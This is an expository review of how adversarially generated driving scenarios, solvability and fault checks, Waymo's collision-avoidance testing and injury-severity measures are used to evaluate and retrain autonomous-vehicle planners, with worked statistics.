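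Mei and colleagues developed AlignADV, a training method that builds on CAT. As in CAT, a network proposes 32 paths for the attacking car in each recorded scene. Nobody can try every possible driving policy, so the researchers used a single rule-based expert to decide which paths are solvable. The expert is given the exact future path of every other car. It steers along its lane, brakes hard if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and speeds up if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of the route.

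The network was then fine-tuned by direct preference optimization, which makes preferred examples more likely and rejected ones less likely. In most pairs, the preferred example was a solvable path and the rejected one an unsolvable path from the same scene. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained about as close.

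The original 4% figure for unsolvable paths is a share of all proposed paths. CAT attacks with the path that scores highest for collision risk, so the unsolvable share among actual attacks was probably higher.

AlignADV also chooses scenarios to suit the current policy. The chance of selecting a scenario is proportional to

1 − predicted probability that the current policy succeeds

A scenario with a 20% predicted chance of success is therefore eight times as likely to be selected as one with a 90% chance. A second network makes the predictions and updates them every 25,000 training steps. Its inputs include the policy's actions in 149 standard situations and in situations recorded during earlier runs of the scenario. In the 10% of cases with the highest predicted chance of failure, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. Without the solvability check, selecting scenarios by predicted failure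 would favour unsolvable ones, because the policy always fails in them.

Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others. The naïve policy is the one trained only on recordings.

| Training | Collisions, ordinary | Route completion, ordinary | Collisions, adversarial | Route completion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recordings only | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% |
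| CAT | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% |
| solvable attacks, random selection | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% |
| full method | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% |

Compared with training on recordings, the full method reduced collisions by 37% in ordinary scenarios and 22% in adversarial ones. The policy also covered more of its route, so driving less does not explain the reduction. Mei and colleagues do not state the number of training runs. If there were three per method, and the spreads are standard deviations, the margins of error would be 5.2 and 6.1 points, smaller than the reductions of 6.9 and 8.9 points.

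The benefit of solvable attacks alone is less certain. With random selection, they reduced collisions relative to CAT by 1.2 points in ordinary scenarios and 2.5 in adversarial ones. Even with five runs per method, the margins of error would be 3.0 and 2.4 points, respectively.

### Whether the test attacks were solvable

Mei and colleagues do not say which generator produced the adversarial test scenarios or whether they removed unsolvable ones. Both omissions affect how to interpret the fall from 40.31% to 31.37%.

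If the attacks came from the original generator, some of the collisions were probably unavoidable, and the 22% reduction understates the improvement. Suppose a fifth of the test scenarios were unsolvable, so every policy crashed in them. Avoidable collisions would then have fallen from 20.3 to 11.4 per 100 scenarios, a reduction of 44%.

If the attacks came from the fine-tuned generator, nearly all of them were probably solvable. But part of the gain could then come from testing the policy against the same generator it was trained with, an advantage seen in the SAGE cross-test.

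The ordinary scenarios have neither problem. No generator altered them, and each contains a human drive that shows a collision could be avoided. Nearly all the collisions in them should have been avoidable, so the fall in the collision rate from 18.65% to 11.80% is better evidence of safer driving than the larger fall in adversarial scenarios. The exceptions are some collisions in which a recorded car hit a slow ego vehicle from behind.

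Running the expert through the test attacks would have resolved the ambiguity with little effort. If the generator tailors its attacks to each policy, the tester has to check each policy's attacks separately, because one policy may face more unsolvable scenarios than another.

### CARS: replacing the driver after a collision

The expert in AlignADV shows whether a well-informed driver could escape. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assigns fault using a stricter standard of solvability, which is whether an ordinary careful driver could escape. Its generator, CARS, selects the nearby car most likely to come into conflict with the ego vehicle and can switch to another as traffic changes. A network trained by reinforcement learning then drives the selected car towards the ego vehicle.

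After a collision, Xiao and colleagues replay the scenario with the adversary's path fixed and a reference driver controlling the ego vehicle's speed. They attribute the collision to the driving policy if the reference driver avoids it. Their main reference driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which comes from UN Regulation 157, the international rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems. It reacts after 0.75 seconds, braking gently when the risk is moderate and at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. It cannot steer away from the ego vehicle's original path.

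They repeated the check with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances. The table shows the share of collisions attributed to the driving policy under each reference, in urban scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the adversary's motion was infeasible, meaning it exceeded 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking, 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, or 12.65 m/s³ of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

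| Generator and planner | FSM | Japanese model | RSS | Infeasible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| rule-based, inspired by CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| CARS, simpler version of the planner | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 0.04% |
| CARS, different planner (CTG) | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% | 0.02% |

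In more than nine out of ten STRIVE collisions, the reference driver crashed too. Most crashes in a before-and-after test with those scenarios would be ones that a careful driver could not have prevented by braking. SafeSim's figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 29 collisions.

The reward that trains CARS's adversary has no term for fault. It favours approaching the ego vehicle steadily before hitting it, which probably gives the reference driver time to respond.

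A scenario can be unsolvable even if all the motion in it is feasible, since a car can cut in too late for a collision to be avoided without breaking any physical limit. The infeasible share is also an average over time steps, so a low share could still include one impossible movement just before impact. Xiao and colleagues checked for this and found no infeasible step in 352 of the 362 collisions attributed under FSM.

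CARS still produced mostly attributable collisions when the planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the path, was changed and the adversary was not retrained. This makes it promising for before-and-after tests, although the paper includes no test of a retrained policy. A tester should compare attributed collisions per episode, because the attributed share alone does not measure safety. The percentages imply about 408 collisions with the original planner, 180 with the simpler version and 315 with CTG. If all three planners faced the same number of scenes, the simpler version crashed less than half as often as the original, but its attributed share was almost the same.

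### Reaction time, friction and road law

The obvious objection is that these labels depend on what the tester assumes a driver can do. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, call a collision avoidable if, at any of the moments they check in the two seconds before it, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of space to one side or enough clear road to stop. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

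v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where v is the speed in m/s and 6.5 m/s² is the assumed maximum braking. At 20 m/s this gives 32 metres. Adding FSM's reaction time of 0.75 seconds raises it to 47 metres. Without the reaction time, but on the slipperiest road in the ARC experiment, it would be 53 metres. A collision with 40 metres of clear road ahead and no space to the side therefore counts as avoidable under the original formula, but not after either change. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the values themselves and did not take them from a validated standard.

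The reference driver models in regulations also need checking. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the two models from Regulation 157 on 38 real cut-ins where a human driver had narrowly avoided a crash. One, a version of the Japanese model, generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three cases. A tester relying on it would have excused three collisions that real drivers avoided. The other, FSM, braked much earlier than the humans, and the researchers consider it overly careful. A tester relying on FSM could therefore blame a policy for collisions that most good drivers would also have had.

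*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), which proposed FSM, argues that early braking is justified because good drivers anticipate danger. It found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios, and that FSM classified real traffic better than three other models. A regulator may reasonably want automated vehicles to meet that higher standard. But a collision attributed to the vehicle under FSM then means that it failed to drive defensively, and an average driver might have crashed too.

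Xiao and colleagues also argue that their figure is a lower bound. If FSM avoids a collision by braking, the collision was avoidable, and a driver who could also steer might have avoided more. This is correct for an adversary on a fixed path, but one that reacted to the braking might still have caused a crash. Whether a collision was avoidable doesn't depend on who was legally at fault, so a collision with a car that ran a red light can count against the policy if FSM would have braked in time. That is reasonable in a safety test, since retraining can only change how the ego vehicle drives.

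CARS has a serious gap when retraining has made a policy too cautious. In its replay, the reference driver starts from the ego vehicle's original speeds and can only drive more slowly. If the policy brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, the reference driver brakes at least as much and is hit too, so CARS would classify the collision as unpreventable. A policy that replaced frontal collisions with rear-end ones could therefore look safer, so the tester should also report all collisions.

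Using several reference drivers shows how much the attribution of collisions depends on the choice of reference. In the main CARS test, 73.8% of collisions were attributable under all three references, 2.2% under none, and the remaining 24% under only one or two. If retraining reduces attributed collisions under all three, the choice of reference does not affect the direction of the result.

The size of the reduction is more sensitive to the choice of reference driver. In the example with 100 scenarios, a more capable reference driver might find that only 20 were unsolvable. Avoidable collisions would then fall from 30 to 20, a reduction of a third instead of a half, although retraining still prevented the same ten collisions. The tester can also use the driving policies' results to correct the labels. If either policy gets through an "unsolvable" scenario and covers enough of its route,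 the tester should count that scenario as solvable for both.

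## Severity and a human reference: Waymo's collision avoidance testing

A collision count that leaves out unavoidable collisions still doesn't measure how severe the remaining ones are. The robotaxi company Waymo scores its software on both the number of collisions and the risk of serious injury, and compares each with what an attentive human driver would have achieved in the same conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, one of several that Waymo uses to decide whether software is ready to drive without a person at the wheel.

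### Where the conflicts come from

In every scenario, another road user starts the conflict, for example by running a red light or stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and the software has to brake or swerve. Waymo's engineers first list the combinations of road user, manoeuvre and road layout that could lead to a conflict in the planned service area. They then check the list against police crash databases, dashcam footage, recordings of ordinary drivers and events from Waymo's own test drives.

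They then stage many of the conflicts on a closed track, with trained drivers or mannequins, and record the car's sensor data. In simulation, they can change the other road user's position or speed to make the manoeuvre more dangerous, and test new software on the altered version. If a conflict is too dangerous or impractical to stage, they build it entirely in simulation.

The set for San Francisco and central Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo sorts them into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. To pass, the software must do at least as well as the human model in every group, on both collisions and serious-injury events. This is stricter than the GAMAB rule, under which good results with cut-ins could make up for bad ones with pedestrians. But Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results can't show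 how many crashes a new release would prevent on the road.

The engineers also check that the collision rate in each group of scenarios depends on how good the driver is. They vary the human model's response time, and if the collision rate in a group barely changes, they add scenarios to that group. This keeps a group from consisting mainly of unsolvable or very easy scenarios.

Chance variation in the simulator is small. When Waymo tested the same software about ten times, 95% of the changes in a scenario group's collision score were within 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. Before each launch, testers repeat about 70 scenarios on the track with soft mannequins to check that the simulation produces at least as many collisions as the real car has.

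### How quickly the human model reacts

Waymo's human model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger, which no real driver manages.

The FSM reference driver used with CARS always reacts after 0.75 seconds. People react sooner when a danger develops quickly, so NIEON's response time depends on the ramp-up time, which runs from the first surprising sign of a conflict until the conflict is clear. For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's published formula is

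response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Brake lights would start the timing on an open road but not in front of a red traffic light, where the driver behind expects them. The ramp-up ends when the car ahead appears to grow at 0.05 radians per second in the following driver's view. If the conflict is clear at once, NIEON responds after 0.63 seconds. If it takes two seconds to become clear, NIEON responds after 1.57 seconds, and at 20 m/s the car travels another 19 metres in the extra time.

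The formula comes from only 36 crashes and near-crashes, in which people marked both moments by hand. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation in response time. Waymo fitted separate models for other kinds of conflict. This makes sense because *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes drivers who see an oncoming car and wait before they respond.

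Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering the constant, which is 0.63 in this formula. It uses a lower constant for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. Once NIEON reacts, it brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², in a straight line or while swerving left or right. Waymo simulates all three responses and keeps the best. A real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome, so this makes NIEON harder to beat.

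### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's software and NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a service. In 39 simulations, the software replaced a driver who had to respond to another road user's surprising action. In 20 of these, it drove so that no emergency arose, and in three a car hit it from behind, which the researchers considered unavoidable, leaving 16 conflicts.

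The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced serious-injury risk by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. The version that Scanlon and colleagues (2026) published with SAE gives the same figures.

The difference between 12 and 10 is weak evidence. NIEON crashed in all four conflicts in which the software crashed, and in two more. If the two were equally good, two disagreements would favour the same driver half the time. The injury figures are more informative, because the software had the lower risk in all six conflicts in which either crashed. For equally good drivers, the chance of six results in the same direction is 1 in 32. The software also left 7% of the original injury risk, compared with NIEON's 16%. It did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six conflicts, NIEON had not begun to brake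 or swerve before the impact.

This study compares driving software with NIEON, a model of a human driver. To measure the effect of retraining, a tester would put the naïve policy, the retrained policy and NIEON through the same conflicts.

### From an impact to a probability of injury

Scanlon and colleagues estimate the injury risk of a collision between vehicles in four steps:

1. The simulation gives the speed, heading and point of contact of each vehicle at impact.
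2. A momentum calculation turns these into the delta-V, which is the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash, and the main direction of the force.
3. A risk curve fitted to real crashes turns the delta-V and the direction into the probability of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a six-level medical scale.
4. The researchers take the highest probability for any modelled occupant and add up these values over all collisions.

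For pedestrians and cyclists, the risk curves use the impact speed instead.

The second step matters because the same impact is worse for the lighter vehicle. In the simplest case, where the two vehicles move together after the crash,

delta-V of vehicle 1 = closing speed × m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. Two equal cars closing at 20 m/s each have a delta-V of 10 m/s. If one weighs half as much as the other, its delta-V is 13.3 m/s and the heavier car's is 6.7 m/s.

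The direction of impact matters because the side of a car protects its occupants less than the front. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* found that moderate or severe brain injuries were 2.19 times as common among occupants whose delta-V was mainly sideways as among those whose delta-V was mainly forwards or backwards, even though the sideways group had a lower total delta-V. Waymo uses a curve that covers every direction, from *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes* by McMurry, Cormier and colleagues. Testers elsewhere could use the public curves for frontal, rear-end and all crashes from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, although these come from a sample with relatively many severe crashes.

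An invented example shows how retraining can reduce collisions and increase injuries. Suppose that the risk of serious injury at a delta-V of v metres per second is

- frontal impact: 1/(1 + e^(6 − 0.35v))
- side impact: 1/(1 + e^(4.5 − 0.35v))

Each policy drives 1,000 episodes in which another car cuts in. The naïve policy brakes late and often rear-ends that car at low speed. The retrained policy swerves, which usually avoids a collision but sometimes puts its own car in the path of a faster vehicle.

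| Collision | Delta-V | Risk of serious injury | Naïve policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runs into the car that cut in | 4 m/s | 1.0% | 50 | 15 |
| swerves and is hit in the side | 10 m/s | 26.9% | 0 | 5 |
| all collisions | | | 50 | 20 |
| expected crashes with a serious injury | | | 0.50 | 1.49 |

Collisions fall by 60%, but the expected number of serious-injury crashes triples. Two side impacts among the 20 collisions would be enough to make the retrained policy more harmful. If the five severe impacts had been frontal, with the same delta-V, each would have carried a 7.6% risk, and the expected number would have been 0.53, about the same as before retraining.

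A few severe crashes dominate such a sum, so it is less certain than the collision count. When collisions are rare, the approximate 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(Σp²)

where p is the injury risk of each collision and the sum covers both policies. Here the increase is 1.0 ± 1.2, which could be chance, although the fall in collisions is clear. With 4,000 episodes per policy and the same rates, the increase would be 1.0 ± 0.6 per 1,000 episodes. A tester who plans only enough episodes to compare collision rates may therefore miss an increase in injuries.

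Waymo's pass rule uses a cut-off instead of this sum. Kusano and colleagues count a collision between vehicles as a serious-injury event if the estimated risk is at least 5%. The cut-off is 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In the example, the count would rise from zero to five, so the rule would detect the problem. But for collisions between vehicles, the rule treats a 6% risk the same as a 60% risk. It would also count 100 such collisions with a 4% risk each as zero events, although about four of them would cause a serious injury, so a tester should report the sum as well.

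### Half as many failures, at nine times the speed

*Evaluation as Evolution* contains a real example of this conflict between frequency and severity. Its method, E², uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic traffic in small steps. E² selects a few cars that repeatedly come close to others and steers them towards a collision with adjustable intensity. The simulator recalculates the paths as the ego vehicle moves, so these cars can react to it.

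The researchers attacked three planners at an intensity of 2.0:

| Planner | Failure rate | Mean relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| lane-graph planner, follows rules | 51.43% | 2.11 m/s |
| IDM | 51.43% | 2.23 m/s |
| BITS, partly learned | 25.71% | 19.70 m/s |

BITS failed half as often as the lane-graph planner, but its impacts were about nine times as fast. If all the cars had equal mass and the invented frontal curve applied at these average speeds, BITS would cause about ten times as many serious-injury crashes per run. That ratio depends heavily on the curve, but ranking the two by failure rate alone would be misleading.

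The crash counts are probably small. The failure rates match 18, 18 and 9 failures in 35 runs. If those are the counts, the difference in failure rate is 26 ± 22 percentage points, and the average speed for BITS comes from nine crashes. The impact directions are also unclear, because each planner's shares of front, side and rear collisions add up to more than its failure rate. The comparison shows that a failure rate can hide more severe crashes, but not that retraining causes them, because these are three different planners.

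The researchers also fine-tuned the lane-graph planner on E²'s attacks. On the scenes used for tuning, failures fell by 100% at an intensity of 1.0 and by 43% at 2.0. On separate scenes, failures fell by between 30% and 37.5%. The results on separate scenes are better evidence because the researchers also used the tuning scenes to choose the training settings.

Some of the gain may come from extra caution. On the separate scenes, mean acceleration fell by 98% and 131%, which the researchers interpret as more conservative driving. The 131% fall is possible only if braking counts as negative acceleration, so in that case the car seems to have gone from speeding up on average to slowing down. The discussion of these results doesn't cover impact speed, so the fine-tuned planner may have crashed less often but no less severely.

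### How Waymo approves a release

Collision avoidance testing is now one of twelve criteria for approving a release, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company applies them before it makes any safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Waymo still referred to the criteria in September 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

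Several of the other criteria cover what a conflict test leaves out. One compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. Another focuses on situations with a high potential for injury. A third sets limits on improper stops, slow driving and delays to other vehicles, which should expose a policy that avoids collisions by driving very little.

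For each method, a named owner reports to a committee of senior leaders, which recommends a decision to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release for a limited number of miles or certain places, and the company introduces it in stages. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release.

### Where a comparison with NIEON can mislead

NIEON takes over from the software when the conflict begins, so it starts with the software's speed and position. If a retrained policy approaches junctions faster, NIEON starts at that higher speed too. Both may then crash more often, while the difference between them stays the same.

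Something similar happened between two Waymo releases in one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians. The older release braked lightly and passed close by, while the newer one braked earlier and harder. The newer release had more simulated collisions, but only one more relative to NIEON, whose behaviour had also changed. Waymo accepted the result without further tests because the release still met the standard and drove more cautiously. That may have been right, but Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of extra collisions or their severity. A before-and-after test should report both, alongside the comparison with NIEON.

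The share of conflicts that end without a collision has a related weakness, because it does not reflect how many conflicts a policy gets into. In the fatal-crash study, the software entered 16 conflicts and prevented collisions in 12 of them, or 75%. Suppose a retrained version was worse at anticipating trouble, entered 30 conflicts and prevented collisions in 24. Its success rate would rise to 80%, but it would crash six times instead of four. The tester should therefore divide collisions by all episodes.

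Another limit is that the other road user in a scenario built from a recording may follow a fixed path, as in CAT, whereas a real driver might brake and end up where the ego vehicle is swerving. Scanlon and colleagues used one reconstruction of each crash and did not rigorously test small variations in the other driver's behaviour. Waymo's collision count also excludes impacts only to the rear of its car, and the test doesn't estimate later collisions with other traffic. Like CARS, it can therefore miss the harm from needless braking.

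Waymo keeps a fixed set of scenarios so that it can compare releases. That comparison is difficult if an adversary creates new scenarios for every version. But Waymo's developers also use the set in daily work, so it is not a held-out test, and the software may improve more on these scenarios than on others. New events from the road offer a partial check on this. When Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken control, 106 were of a kind the set did not yet cover. A tester could run both policies on such events before the developers see them.

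Waymo also designs the scenarios, sets the human standard and runs the test. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the standard but give no scores for the 35 groups, and Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. According to a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings* (2025), an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo by reviewing documents and interviewing staff. The audit supports the claim that Waymo follows its procedures, but outsiders still can't repeat the collision tests.

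The two reference drivers from UN Regulation 157, FSM and the Japanese driver model, are public alternatives to NIEON. Anyone can run them in the same conflicts as the naïve and retrained policies, without relying on the company's choice of standard. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the models' fixed response times are less realistic than NIEON's. The regulation also covers only automated lane keeping, so the models would need extending before anyone could use them to assess conflicts like the six that NIEON failed to prevent, in which a vehicle turned left across the car's path.

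## Planners fine-tuned in 2026: repaired scenarios, new failures and an outside benchmark

A retrained policy can have fewer collisions overall and still crash in scenarios that the original policy handled safely. Testers have to compare the two policies scenario by scenario to find these new failures. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) published counts of both repairs and new failures for a method designed to leave good driving unchanged.

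### Changing a policy only where it is about to fail

Recoverability Policy Editing defines the feasible set as every situation from which the naïve policy would keep the car safe indefinitely. The recoverable set contains the situations outside the feasible set from which other actions could still bring the car safely back into it.

Suppose a naïve policy can handle a cut-in only if the gap is at least 20 metres. On an open road, the policy's car is in the feasible set. If another car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the naïve policy will eventually hit it, but harder braking would restore the gap, so the situation is recoverable. If the other car cuts in 3 metres ahead, the situation may be unrecoverable.

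The edited policy chooses

action = naïve action + g × correction

The gate g is 0 in the feasible set, so the car drives exactly as before. It switches to 1 when the car enters the recoverable set and back to 0 when the car returns to the feasible set. A network learns the correction by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the sooner the car returns to the feasible set. The naïve policy's parameters never change.

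Guan and Li prove that the edited policy never crashes as long as every disturbance leaves the car in one of the two sets. The proof assumes that both sets are known exactly, and that the current situation and the car's action fully determine what happens next. In practice, networks estimate the sets. The gate opens when estimated feasibility is below 0.3 and estimated recoverability is at least 0.1, and closes when estimated feasibility rises above 0.9. The network for the feasible set learned from simulated drives of limited length, so a drive that ended just before a crash counted as safe. Uncertain manoeuvres by other drivers undermine the second assumption. The guarantee therefore covers only the ideal method, and evidence for the trained version has to come from tests.

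### 117 repairs and 13 new failures

Guan and Li tested the policies in 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded urban driving. They counted a scenario as unsafe if the car collided or left the drivable area. The naïve policy was unsafe in 244 scenarios and safe in the other 1,464. For comparison, they retrained the whole policy by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios that became unsafe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
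|---|---|---|---|
| naïve | – | – | 244 |
| edited | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 13 of 1,464 (0.9%) | 140 |
| reinforcement learning | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 593 of 1,464 (40.5%) | 726 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but this figure is based only on the repaired scenarios. With the 13 new failures included, the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%, from 244 to 140.

The two methods repaired almost the same number of scenarios, but reinforcement learning nearly tripled the number of unsafe scenarios. It trained only on scenarios that the naïve policy had failed, and it could change every parameter, so it was prone to the kind of forgetting seen in the ARC experiment. Mixing ordinary scenarios into its training might have prevented much of the damage, so this version of reinforcement learning is a weak baseline.

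The trained gate opened in about 85 (5.8%) of the scenarios that the naïve policy had handled safely. In the rest, the edited policy drove exactly like the naïve one, so if the simulator is repeatable, all 13 new failures came from those 85. An ideal gate would have stayed closed in all 85, except where the naïve policy would have crashed after the scenario ended.

A repaired scenario can still be a near miss. In one scenario, the naïve policy slowed down for a red light and collided with a car coming from the side. The edited policy instead sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and passed with 53 centimetres to spare. This counts as a full success in the safety count, which covers only collisions and departures from the drivable area. A red-light violation would not be counted either.

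The benefit depends on how often the naïve policy fails. In this test it failed in 14% of scenarios, many of them chosen because they were hazardous. If it failed in only 1% of scenarios in ordinary traffic, and the rates of repair and new failure stayed the same, editing would repair 4.8 failures per 1,000 scenarios and add 8.8, making the car less safe. Editing would break even at a failure rate of about 1.8%. The gate would probably open less often in ordinary traffic and so cause fewer new failures, but a tester would need to measure this.

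### Four outcomes for every scenario

These counts come from a paired comparison, in which both policies drive the same scenarios. The tester gives them the same starting positions, random seeds and rules for other road users, then sorts the scenarios by outcome. Here is an invented result for 1,000 scenarios:

| | Retrained policy safe | Retrained policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve policy safe | 880 (safe with both) | 20 (newly failing) |
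| Naïve policy fails | 60 (repaired) | 40 (failing with both) |

The failure rate fell from 10% to 6%. In 920 scenarios the outcome was the same for both policies, so they do not help to show which policy is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 80. If the two policies were equally safe, a changed outcome would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, like heads and tails. The test statistic is

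z = (repaired − newly failing) / √(repaired + newly failing)

= (60 − 20) / √80 = 4.5

This is far above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the policies were equally safe, fewer than one test in 100,000 would give a value beyond 4.5 in either direction.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version of the test for small counts. This version takes the exact two-sided probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results, then subtracts the probability of the observed split. In 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The traditional exact test was much more likely to miss real differences.

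With pairing, a smaller test can be enough. In 250 scenarios with the same proportions, there would be 15 repairs and 5 new failures, giving a mid-p value of 0.027, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A tester who treated the same results as two independent samples would find a fall of 4 ± 4.7 percentage points in the failure rate and could not rule out chance.

However, McNemar's test can show a clear improvement even when retraining causes many new failures. A fall from 100 failures to 60 could come from 40 repairs and no new failures, or from 100 repairs and 60 new failures. The improvement would be significant in both cases (z = 6.3 and 3.2), but in the second case the naïve policy would have avoided all 60 remaining failures.

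The tester should therefore examine the new failures individually, including their severity and how often such situations occur in ordinary traffic.

Machine-learning researchers call these new failures negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of classifier updates, measures them as a share of all cases, which is 2% in the example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides that share by the new model's error rate to find what fraction of the new model's errors the update caused. The result is a third in the example. In the nuPlan test, it is 9% for the edited policy and 82% for the one retrained by reinforcement learning.

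Some outcomes change even when the policy does not, as in the CARLA scenario that gave two different results with the same random seed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of CARLA driving scenarios to be potentially "flaky", meaning that their outcome can vary between identical runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports the same problem in various other common simulators.

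Suppose that in 40 of the 1,000 scenarios, each policy fails at random half the time. On average, these scenarios add 10 repairs and 10 new failures, which cancel out in the net figure but would account for half of the 20 new failures in the table. The tester can estimate this effect by running the naïve policy twice and making the same table for the two runs.

Toss-ups are a bigger problem for a tester who reruns only the scenarios that the naïve policy failed. About half of the toss-ups among those scenarios would appear repaired even without retraining, and the rerun could not show any new failures to offset them.

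### Fifty attacks made for each planner

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generated scenes, fine-tuned two planners on them, and tested the planners on another team's benchmark. The planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, are end-to-end, meaning they turn camera images directly into a planned path. In about 96% of their collisions on the benchmark, they had detected the other vehicle but did not avoid it, so the researchers retrained only the planning part.

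The aim was to find attacks that target each planner's own weaknesses. Finding one requires calculating how a small change in the attacker's steering or acceleration would affect the planner's path. The planner needs images, and rendering a single scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. One attack would need about sixty renderings.

To avoid this, the researchers built a surrogate for each planner. It copies the planning part exactly, but a small added network feeds that part the positions of the road and other road users instead of images. The program adjusts the attacker's controls until the attacker reaches the planner's predicted path at the same moment as the ego vehicle. It also searches over different timings and angles of approach, because a single search tends to find the same failure repeatedly.

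A separate search then looked for an escape path that stayed at least 4 metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay. It found none for 15% of the attacks, and the researchers discarded these as unavoidable. In the remaining scenes, the planner learned to imitate the escape path. Each planner trained on 50 such scenes, which made up about 14% of the training samples, and the rest were ordinary recordings.

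### Results on NeuroNCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which is modelled on the European crash-avoidance tests for new cars. It inserts a vehicle into 14 recorded sequences from the nuScenes dataset. The inserted vehicle is stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaches head-on in that lane, or crosses from the side. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, direction and speed.

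The test is closed-loop. A neural network trained on the recorded drive renders what the cameras would see from the car's new position, the planner responds, and the car moves accordingly. A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 × (1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction)

with a minimum of 0. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. The figures after it are averages over three training runs, and the ± values are standard deviations.

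| Planner | Collision rate | Stationary score | Frontal score | Side score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, before | 28.0% | 4.94 | 3.69 | 3.40 |
| SparseDrive, after | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 5.00 | 4.01 | 4.91 |
| DiffusionDrive, before | 37.5% | 4.81 | 3.22 | 2.85 |
| DiffusionDrive, after | 19.2% ± 4.6 | 4.97 | 3.86 | 4.35 |

Both reductions are too large to attribute to chance in training. With three runs, the 95% margin on the average after fine-tuning is about 2 points for SparseDrive and 11 for DiffusionDrive, compared with falls of 15.8 and 18.3 points. These margins do not include uncertainty from the choice of the 14 sequences.

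Extra training alone does not explain the reductions either. Seyam and colleagues used the same procedure to fine-tune each planner on 50 scenes with scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles. SparseDrive then crashed in 17.9% of runs and DiffusionDrive in 34.3%. When the planners were instead fine-tuned on 50 scenes of recovery from small deviations, with no attacker, the rates were 23.8% and 34.7%.

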